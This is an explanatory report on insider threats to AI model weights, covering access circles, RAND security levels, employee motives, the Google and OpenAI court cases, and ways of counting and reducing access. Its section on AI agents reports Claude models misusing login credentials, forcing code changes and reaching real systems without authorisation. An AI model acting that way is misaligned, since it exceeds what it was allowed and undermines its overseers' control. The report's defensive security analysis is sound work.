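# Insider threats to AI model weights: staff and clients who may not share the aim of keeping them secure

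## Model weights and the people who can reach them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. In a language model, they are the multipliers in the many layers of arithmetic that turn incoming text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Running a model also takes chips, software and a description of the architecture, the order in which the calculations happen, but the weights hold most of what a company paid for in training. The company cannot keep the weights from everybody, because researchers study the model, engineers serve it to customers and technicians maintain the machines. Security specialists call it exfiltration when data leaves the place where its owner means to keep it. The insider threat to model weights is exfiltration by or through people to whom the owner has given access.

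Model weights are worth stealing because a model costs far less to run than to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model of that generation at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

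Companies rarely publish the size of their strongest closed models, but in 2024 RAND put some of them at a terabyte or more. Anyone can measure Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI whose weights are free to download. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, or about 1.4 terabytes. At 16 bits each, a common format, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes. When Moonshot AI released it in the summer of 2026, the company ranked it behind the two strongest closed models of the time and ahead of the others it tested, so it is a fair stand-in for a leading model, though not an exact one. A file of this size takes time to move and shows up in network traffic, which RAND counts as an advantage for the defender, but it also fits on a portable drive.

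Most people who use a leading model send text to the company's machines and get text back, so the company can log or block their requests, suspend their accounts or swap the model for a safer version. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the company cannot see the requests or use any of these controls. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals out again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible because the maker cannot take the copies back. Both documents concern models whose makers publish the weights on purpose, but someone who steals the weights of a closed model can do the same things with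 them. A thief may also keep the theft secret, so the maker may not learn for a long time that a second copy exists.

Model weights are useless without hardware to run them. One user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running Kimi K3 on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. Few hobbyists own such machines, but cloud companies rent them out, and a rival firm or a government would have little trouble getting them.

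### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors, staff of partner companies and a cleaner with a key to the server room. The term describes a person's position and does not imply wrongdoing. Having access does not mean having permission to do everything that access makes possible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), classes an insider who passes material to an unauthorised party as acting without authorisation, even if their access was legitimate.

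Some insiders act deliberately. A disgruntled engineer may copy the weights, a rival may pay an insider to copy them, or an intelligence service may have trained someone for the job before the company advertised it.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm but make mistakes or have poor security habits. For example, a researcher who finds the approved server slow might copy the weights to another one and forget about the copy. This is common enough that RAND's benchmark for a moderately secure company allows for stray copies on the internal network, and requires the company either to prevent copies that break its storage rules or to search for them regularly.

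In the remaining cases, an outsider uses an insider's account or exploits an insider's trust. The attackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management and reached tens of millions of background-check records used a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor, so in a log their activity would have looked like the subcontractor's. RAND points out that a recruiter can also hide who is behind a request and fit the story to the target, telling an employee who thinks the company should be more open that the plan is to promote openness, or one who thinks AI is moving too fast that the plan is to slow it down. That employee acts deliberately but is deceived about the purpose, so the line between the deliberate insider and the exploited one is not sharp.

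Whether an insider leaks the weights by mistake or on purpose matters mostly for choosing defences. Security training reduces mistakes but does little about a planted agent. A background check might catch the agent, but it won't identify an engineer who will make a mistake when tired. Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights helps in either case, and the company doesn't have to guess at motives, which it cannot observe.

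A person can fail to share the aim of keeping the weights secure without opposing it. Many are indifferent because security is somebody else's job, and others care more about meeting a deadline than following a storage rule. A client's staff answer to the client, which may have little interest in protecting another company's property. Some people disagree with the secrecy itself, and a few of those would act on it. Someone who fully shares the aim may still give in to extortion, such as a threat against their family. RAND's list of attack routes also includes one in which some or all of the organisation's executives approve access to the weights, often covertly.

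### The circles of access

Several groups of people can reach the weights of a commercial model, and they reach them in different ways.

| Who | Example | What the access amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the file | An engineer who sets up the model in a new data centre | A complete copy |
| People who can run code on it | A researcher who retrains the model or studies its inner workings | Use of the weights, often with the ability to read them all |
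| People who can change the code guarding it | A developer who maintains the login system or the storage settings | No copy, but the power to let someone make one |
| Operators of the machines | A technician at a cloud provider | Physical contact with the hardware that holds the weights |
| Clients | A bank that queries the model over the internet; a government agency that runs it on its own servers | Answers only, for the bank; a copy of the file on the agency's premises |

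RAND uses the term "sensitive interactions" for direct access to the weights, to code that can access them, or to code and configuration files that affect the system's security. The term covers the work of engineers, researchers and security developers. Even a developer who has never accessed the weights can weaken the controls that protect them.

Some people who are only meant to run code on the weights can also copy them. RAND notes that many existing workflows give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. A company that counts only the people with formal permission to copy the weights will therefore undercount those who could. How far to reduce that number is disputed, and RAND proposes separate headcount limits for different kinds of access.

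RAND does not regard disk encryption, the usual reassurance about the people who operate the machines, as enough on its own against someone with physical access. Such access extends to the staff of any service who enter the room, even if their work does not concern the computers. Clients who only query the model are much less able to take anything, but they could still train their own model to imitate its answers. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its attack routes even though no file leaves the building.

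The more copies of the weights a company keeps, the more groups of people can reach them. RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installation on a client's premises. Each setting can have its own copy and its own staff.

By 2026 some of those with access were AI agents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society where AI security most needed work. The resulting priorities include vetting staff for access to sensitive AI capabilities and planning for AI agents that attack the infrastructure they run on. (The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell security services in this area.) An agent with permission to edit the code that protects the weights is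 in the same position as a developer with that permission, and the same questions apply about how much access it needs.

### Attacker classes and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for comparing defences comes from RAND's 2024 report. It lists 38 attack routes in nine groups, from software flaws and stolen passwords to break-ins, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of people. It also sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system would need to stop it.

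| Level | Attacker class it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill but significant access |
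| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system up to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker, while an SL5 system is defined only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

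RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, but the SL2 threat model excludes them, so a company that meets only SL2 has not claimed to be secure against its own staff. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. It puts them in the same class as criminal hacking groups because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 requires both sets of measures, so a company that has defended only against outside hackers has not reached it. An insider who works for a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop than one acting alone, so the higher levels add further measures. SL4 adds a more advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

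RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that countering it deserves significant effort, but their estimates varied widely on the feasibility of the routes that RAND groups as human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. RAND supports the routes with individual cases, mostly from espionage and ordinary cybercrime. By 2024 it knew of one leading model, or arguably two, that had irreversibly leaked, which is too few to calculate a rate.

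### Weights and know-how

People who work on a model also know how to build one, and this knowledge leaks in different ways from weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They kept its nine groups of attack routes and, drawing on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, identified 44 routes. Six are new and specific to know-how, including drawing someone out in conversation, reading a screen over a colleague's shoulder, and the risk from former employees.

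A company can keep model weights on a few servers and require everyone who needs the model to use it there, and nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an important idea may take only a few sentences to pass on. Limits on how much data can leave a building therefore help protect weights but do almost nothing to protect know-how. When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the company can close their account and, if its controls worked, expect the weights to stay behind, but the researcher still takes what they remember.

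The two losses also differ in what they give the recipient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a weight file provides a working capability at once, whereas a technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to build future models with it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

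Weights and know-how are not fully separate, since a copy of the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A company may still reasonably protect the two at different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. A stated security level is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which of the two it covers.

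## Why some employees may not share the aim of securing the weights

People who work at an AI company have salaries and careers to protect, often stock, and sometimes family in another country. They also have opinions about what the company should do with its models. Keeping the weights secret serves the company, but it serves employees only as far as their interests match the company's. Those interests can differ because of money, a job offer, a tie to a foreign state, a quarrel with a manager, a belief that models should be public or that the company is dangerous, or impatience with a rule that slows work down.

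The evidence for these motives is uneven. Courts have looked closely at both money and service to a foreign state, but have established less about the second. The clearest example of grievance comes from outside AI. The evidence for the two beliefs is mainly people's public arguments, plus RAND's warning that a recruiter could exploit them. No one has proved a theft of weights in either of the two best-documented employee cases, one at Google and one at OpenAI. The Google engineer took designs for chips and supercomputers, and the OpenAI engineer faces a charge of recording conversations. Both cases are useful for studying motive and how a company notices an insider threat, but much less useful for judging how well controls on weights would hold.

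### Money and outside job offers

An employee can profit from an employer's secrets without selling them. They may use the secrets to get a new job more easily, or to persuade investors that they can rebuild what the employer built. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, told investors that he could rebuild what Google had built.

Ding joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors say the thefts began three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he moved more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In the same period, while still employed by Google, he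 discussed becoming the start-up's chief technology officer, then started founding his own AI company in China and acted as its chief executive.

The pages contained know-how about the machines on which Google trains and serves its models, rather than the weights themselves. They covered Google's own chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

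According to the prosecutors' opening statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) summarises, Ding got past Google's internal monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into a note-taking app on his work laptop. He also asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China. Google found out through his own publicity. In late 2023 he spoke at a Chinese technology conference and told potential investors that he could replicate Google's supercomputing platform. When Google learned of the talk, it cut off his network access. That was about a year and a half after the first copying, and he had by then downloaded the documents to his own computer. (The Justice Department writes that he resigned; Bloomberg Government reports that Google dismissed him.)

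Ding's lawyers argued mainly that the documents were not trade secrets. US law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent, with a cartoon marked "Confidential". The lawyers added that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, that single documents were worth little without the billions Google spends on infrastructure, and that Ding had never used, passed on or tried to sell any of the documents.

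After three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The 160,000 figure still matters to anyone who guards weights, because a company that lets most of its staff open a file makes theft easier and gives the thief an argument to use in court, even though it failed in this case.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and let the theft counts stand, Reuters reported. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network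 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions list includes five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). An engineer who cared only about money might not find the prison term very frightening, particularly as it came more than four years after the first copying. An engineer who hoped to found a company may worry more about the sanctions.

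Sometimes the former employer suspects that the new one asked for the material. Fortune (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of encouraging job candidates who still worked at Apple to study confidential documents before their interviews and to bring components and prototypes with them. OpenAI replied that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets."

In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that Li copied confidential files to a personal system around the time Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. These are one side's allegations in a civil suit, and they do not establish that Li took any weights. If they are true, they show that high pay does not guarantee that an employee will protect a company's secrets, since someone who has just become rich has less to lose by leaving.

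### Loyalty to a state, or pressure from one

The jury at Ding's trial also heard evidence that he had a motive besides money. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. Such plans encourage people to come to China and contribute to its economic and technological growth. He wrote that he planned to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level. The Justice Department took this as evidence that he intended to benefit the Chinese state.

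To convict someone of economic espionage, a jury must find that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and Judge Chhabria found that this was not enough to prove that Ding had colluded with the Chinese government. One would expect both a patriot and a founder who needs backing to praise the government's goals in an application for public support.

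The same judge has set a 20 January 2027 trial for Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a Justice Department press release, dates the installation to about 28 September. The room had no camera at the time, but closed-circuit footage showed Alfozan near it on several dates. He was not authorised to enter the room or join meetings there.

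On 5 October, prosecutors say, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. OpenAI told the FBI and fired him, and agents arrested him on 9 October.

Prosecutors have not explained what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. They say company leaders, officials and other executives discussed confidential research and strategy in the room, so a recorder there could have picked up plans and know-how but not a weight file. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

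The alleged link to a state is a job offer. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan was in frequent contact over WhatsApp with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal wrote to him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

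He also told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested and was his to keep, according to prosecutors in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story. If that is right, he stayed for the money even though patriotism gave him a reason to leave. Companies use vesting to retain staff, including those who have already decided to leave.

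Alfozan's lawyers say that he bought the family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation, so that the couple could spend about two months of paternity leave there. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview coming up. Prosecutors stress that a Saudi military official booked a flight out for Alfozan's wife and son after the arrest. The defence answers that the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. One of the lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

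Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept him in custody, troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bail, but released him on 24 November on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

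The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that this argument assumed, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). They then asked the court to send the defendant back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates the hearing to 3 December.

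Officials stressed service to a state as the motive in both cases, but no court has so far found the evidence for it sufficient in either. A company can't infer from these two cases how common state-directed theft is. It may not be rare, since a competent intelligence service would leave less of a trail than a conference talk or a device behind a television, and the people who get caught may not be representative of those who do it.

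Pressure, such as a threat against relatives at home, is even harder to document. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors have described Saudi support for Alfozan's family but no threats. A company could easily confuse support with pressure, since a government might pay for a family's flights as a favour to a citizen or to remind him that it can reach his relatives.

### Grievance

An angry employee may want only to hurt the employer, and needs no buyer to do so. The best example is Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who gave WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which the site began to publish in 2017. Prosecutors argued that he acted out of spite after a feud with a colleague and with managers who, he believed, took the colleague's side. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered possession of child abuse images.

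The CIA investigates its recruits far more thoroughly than a commercial employer can, and it had trusted Schulte with some of its most sensitive software. His quarrel with the agency began after he joined. Staff at an AI company have many possible reasons for a similar quarrel, such as a cancelled project, a dispute over credit for a discovery or a dismissal they think unfair. Revenge has not been the central motive in any of the AI cases so far, and Alfozan's lawyer described him as proud to work at OpenAI. Grievance belongs on the list of motives because it has motivated insiders elsewhere, and because a company that looks only for suspicious payments or foreign contacts would miss it.

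### Belief that models should be open

Some people who work on closed models think the weights should be public. They would argue that outsiders can study a model properly only if they can inspect its internals and run it themselves, and that a company that only sells access can change or withdraw the model whenever it likes. In their view, if a few firms keep the best models to themselves, those firms decide what everyone else may do with them, and universities, small companies and poorer countries depend on their goodwill. They might add that secrecy may not keep the weights from the people it is aimed at. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet stop the most capable states from stealing weights, in which case closed weights deprive the public while the most dangerous thieves still get a copy. The position is not unusual, since Moonshot AI and other companies publish their weights.

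This is a serious argument for publishing weights, but a much weaker one for leaking them. A company that publishes a model can test it first and withhold it if the tests go badly, and it is accountable for the decision. A leaker decides for everyone without these safeguards and cannot take the copies back. Also, if the employee passes the weights privately to a rival or a government, the result is another closed copy held by another powerful organisation, which is the opposite of what the argument supports.

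Only a leak to the whole world fits the ideal of openness, and it would deliver part of what advocates want, because anyone with the hardware could then run the model. But the universities and small firms that openness should help would have good reason to avoid stolen weights, while criminals would not. The gain is also smaller than it was, because anyone who wants a powerful model to study can already download Kimi K3. A leak would add only the difference between the best open model and the best closed one. An advocate could answer that the power lies in this difference. That seems right, but abilities that nobody has yet seen in public hands are also most likely to be found there.

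People who leak in this spirit don't always have a worked-out philosophy, so a company that argues only with employees who do will miss those who act out of enthusiasm. In 2024, the French company Mistral blamed the leak of one of its models on an over-enthusiastic employee of a client.

### Belief that the company should be exposed or slowed

Other employees think their company is building something dangerous, or building it carelessly. Staff learn about a failed safety test long before a regulator does, and the company has commercial reasons to play it down. Confidentiality agreements may cover the facts that the public would need to judge the danger. The case for whistleblowing is that an employee who stays silent out of loyalty helps conceal a risk to people who never agreed to bear it, and that a duty to those people comes before a duty to the employer.

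In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections are too narrow because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories are not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff take concerns about risk to the board, regulators, independent experts and the public. They accepted that companies could insist on proper protection for trade secrets and other intellectual property. Signing the letter did not imply support for leaking weights, and a security team would be wrong to treat the signatories as likely thieves.

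A whistleblower needs to get information out, such as a test result, an ignored warning, or a memo that contradicts what the company told the public. A journalist would learn nothing from reading the weights, which are a file of a trillion numbers. If a model does something its maker denies, such as a hidden behaviour, running it might be the only conclusive proof, but even then an inspector could run it on the company's own machines. Since 2016, US law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of law. This does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is what the signatories complained about. That gap is a reason to create better reporting channels, but posting the weights online would not fill it.

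Leaking a model is close to self-defeating for an employee who fears the model itself, because each copy can run without the maker's safeguards. The employee might hope to slow the company down by destroying its lead, and with it the reward for investing, but the leak would also give rivals the model, and they might speed up. A somewhat better argument for leaking is that it would prove that the company's security is as bad as its critics say. But the employee could prove much the same thing without putting the model at risk, by reporting the hole or demonstrating it with a harmless file.

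### Impatience with rules that slow work

Most employees who weaken security probably don't object to it and simply want to get on with their work. RAND attributes much of the insider risk to people who mean no harm. A rule that adds an hour to a task delays the researcher every time, while the theft it might prevent may never happen and would mainly hurt someone else. Employees may also weaken security by doing favours for each other. Prosecutors say Ding asked someone he knew to swipe his badge so that he would appear to be in the office.

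Managers also face deadlines, and how they respond affects everyone below them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. They said staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and took them to senior leaders and the board. Some became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about OpenAI's technology relatively easily.

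Their main example was OpenAI's code. The company kept most of it in a single repository, which was convenient for engineers but let anyone with access see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have put some attackers off, but an AI agent can now sift through that much material. Research notes on GitHub and Slack raised similar worries. AsiaOne also reports, citing a court filing, that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. A tool that answers any employee's questions about the company is a great help to new staff, but it can also help an employee who wants to misuse the information.

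Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. This makes some sense for a company. A firm that falls a year behind may well lose its customers and investors, whereas a theft is only possible, and a thief who takes this year's model still doesn't have next year's. The argument is weaker for everyone else, because the company would bear only part of the harm if criminals or a hostile state ran a stolen model without safeguards. A board could therefore choose a level of security that suits its shareholders but is too low for the public.

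OpenAI denies that it neglects security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. According to OpenAI, much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls, and the shared repository holds only part of its code and does not contain the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

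In August, before anyone found the recorder, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve the security of its infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a leading company can't trade any speed for security, though it also gives an idea of how much engineering effort security takes. The critics are anonymous and most of their complaints concern code and research notes, so the complaints are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities over those years than of how exposed its weights were.

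### Why an employer cannot read loyalty at hiring

Employers cannot reliably hire only people who share their aims, because an interviewer can observe a candidate's record and answers but not their motives. A candidate who intends harm has every reason to give the expected answers, and an honest candidate may develop a harmful motive only after being hired. Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, did not copy anything until 2022, so his interview could not have uncovered a plan he had not yet formed.

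Alfozan's record would have reassured most employers. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked in the Bay Area for a decade and applied for citizenship. A conviction would mean that this record gave no warning, while an acquittal would mean that an innocent man had the ties to Saudi Arabia that look sinister in a prosecutor's filing. Many engineers at American AI companies have relatives abroad, and job offers from their home countries are common enough. A company that treated such ties as disloyalty would turn away many good people and still miss a disgruntled employee with no foreign ties.

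Employees who are recruited may not know whom they are helping. The royal in the OpenAI case, if prosecutors are right, did not hide his identity. A more careful recruiter can pretend to be hiring for a start-up, and a candidate who wants the job will naturally talk about their work. RAND warns that a recruiter may also fit the story to the employee's ideals. This is even harder to guard against, because the employee could pass any test of loyalty to those ideals, and could sincerely say they would never work for a foreign government and then do so without knowing it.

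The employee is better placed than the employer to recognize that such a story is false, because the request often conflicts with the ideal it appeals to. For example, a group that wanted open models would have no use for a private copy, and a group that feared the model would not ask anyone to make another copy of it.

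## Counting and cutting the number of people with access

Even if a company cannot tell what its employees' motives are, it can limit how many of them could leak the weights. To do that, it first has to know who has access.

### Building the inventory

Before a company can count the people with access, it has to find every copy of the weights, because nobody can list who can reach a forgotten copy. Besides the copy that serves customers, there may be backups, snapshots saved during training, smaller quantised versions that store each weight in fewer bits, and researchers' stray copies. RAND warns that a well-defended system can still lose its weights through a single copy that is less secure. At SL3, it expects the company to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't make another copy at will. Until the weights are stored that way, the company has to keep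 searching for stray copies.

For each copy of the weights, the company lists everyone who can read it, duplicate it or run code on it. It then adds the people who could give that access to themselves or someone else, including developers who can change the code guarding the copy, colleagues who approve those changes, administrators who manage accounts, and anyone who can touch the machines. Administrators are easy to forget because they have no reason to open the weights and may not have permission to, but one who can create an account with the right permissions can open them that way. The list also includes software, since the people who control a backup service that can read every disk can read those disks too. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, the security team tracks which devices, services and processes have access, as well as which individuals.

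Suppose that at a hypothetical company 15 people have permission to copy the weights, 80 researchers can run code that reads them, 200 developers can change the code that guards them, 12 people administer accounts and 30 technicians can enter the server rooms. Counting only formal permission to copy gives 15 people with access, but if nobody has two of these roles, 337 people could play a part in a leak. They do not all pose the same risk, since a technician who removes an encrypted disk still needs the key. The company should list every group and openly assess the risk each one poses.

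Once the company has the list, it can check whether each person needs each right, for how long, and whether they need to be able to use it alone. The usual standard is least privilege, the rule that people get only the access they need for their current task, and only for as long as they need it. RAND includes this rule from SL1 upwards. At SL1 the company assigns rights by a few broad roles, such as engineering or human resources, so an engineer may have rights that only other engineers use. At SL2 the security team frequently removes permissions that people no longer need. At SL3 nobody has permanent access, and everyone has to renew their permissions periodically.

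Access lists often grow because people change projects and nobody remembers to remove their old rights. Automatic expiry deals with this, and it also gives a hacker less time to use a stolen account. It does less against a patient insider, because someone with access one week in four can wait for one of those weeks to steal the weights.

Even a careful inventory can miss a route that nobody intended to create. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and used it for work nobody had assigned them. The key let them use models, and nobody took any weights. The route stayed open for several weeks, mostly because Anthropic didn't know it existed, and Anthropic contained the problem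 within 90 minutes of receiving an outside tip in April 2026.

### AI agents with staff permissions

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that an AI model fits the usual meaning of an insider because it has authorised access and can use it to do damage, whether or not anyone would call the damage intentional. Yet most of the US government's definitions refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency could follow them exactly and leave every AI agent out of its count. The memo is about government agencies and their contractors, but an AI company that counts only its staff makes the same omission. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* used the word "insiders" for both humans and AI.

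An agent often works with the permissions of the employee who started it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), some of the company's coding agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and others did not. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. Very rarely, Claude Opus 4.6, then the model most used inside Anthropic, used login credentials in ways the user had not intended or tried to force its changes into the main version of a code repository.

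An agent may also be able to reach more than anyone planned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for a security evaluation, and a setup mistake in an outside firm's test environment left the models connected to the internet. An inventory that listed only the models' intended access would have missed this access.

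It is not obvious how to count agents when a company may run thousands of copies of one model. It seems safer to treat every agent built on the same model as one insider with all the permissions that any copy has, because a trick that gets one copy to misuse a credential will probably work on the others, and a flaw from training is present in all of them. On that view, narrowing the agents' permissions achieves much more than halving their number, if the remaining agents keep the same permissions. Giving each agent its own account, instead of letting it borrow an employee's, also makes it possible to tell from the logs which agent did what.

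The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among AI security priorities. Such a framework would let a company set and audit each permission separately.

### What each additional person adds

Nobody knows how likely a person with access is to leak the weights in a given year. To see why the number of people matters, assume that the chance is 1 in 10,000 for each of them, and call it p. The figure is purely illustrative. Assume also that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. The chance that one person does not leak is then 1 − p, the chance that none of N people leaks is that number multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one leak is what remains:

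1 − (1 − p)^N

The middle column of the table uses the assumed value of p, and the other columns show the results if that value is ten times too high or too low.

| People with access | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly N times p, so a company that cuts the number of people with access to a fifth also cuts its risk to about a fifth, whatever p is. This is useful because the company can choose N but can't measure p. Risk adds up over years as it does over people, so 100 people with access for ten years carry the same 9.5% risk as 1,000 people with access for one. For the invented company above, the formula gives a risk of 0.15% a year counting only the 15 people with formal permission, and 3.3% counting all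 337.

One reason the assumption of independence is wrong is that colleagues work for the same managers and hear the same news. A mass dismissal, a contract that staff find immoral or the discovery that executives hid a failed safety test could make many of them more likely to leak in the same year. Suppose p, each person's chance of leaking in a year, is zero in nine years out of ten and 1 in 1,000 in the tenth, which still averages 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 people, the risk of at least one leak is 63% in the bad year and 6.3% a year on average, which is less than the 9.5% that independence gives. If the average p stays the same, shared beliefs don't make a first leak more likely, but they concentrate the risk in years when the leaker's colleagues may sympathise, which weakens any safeguard that relies on a colleague to object.

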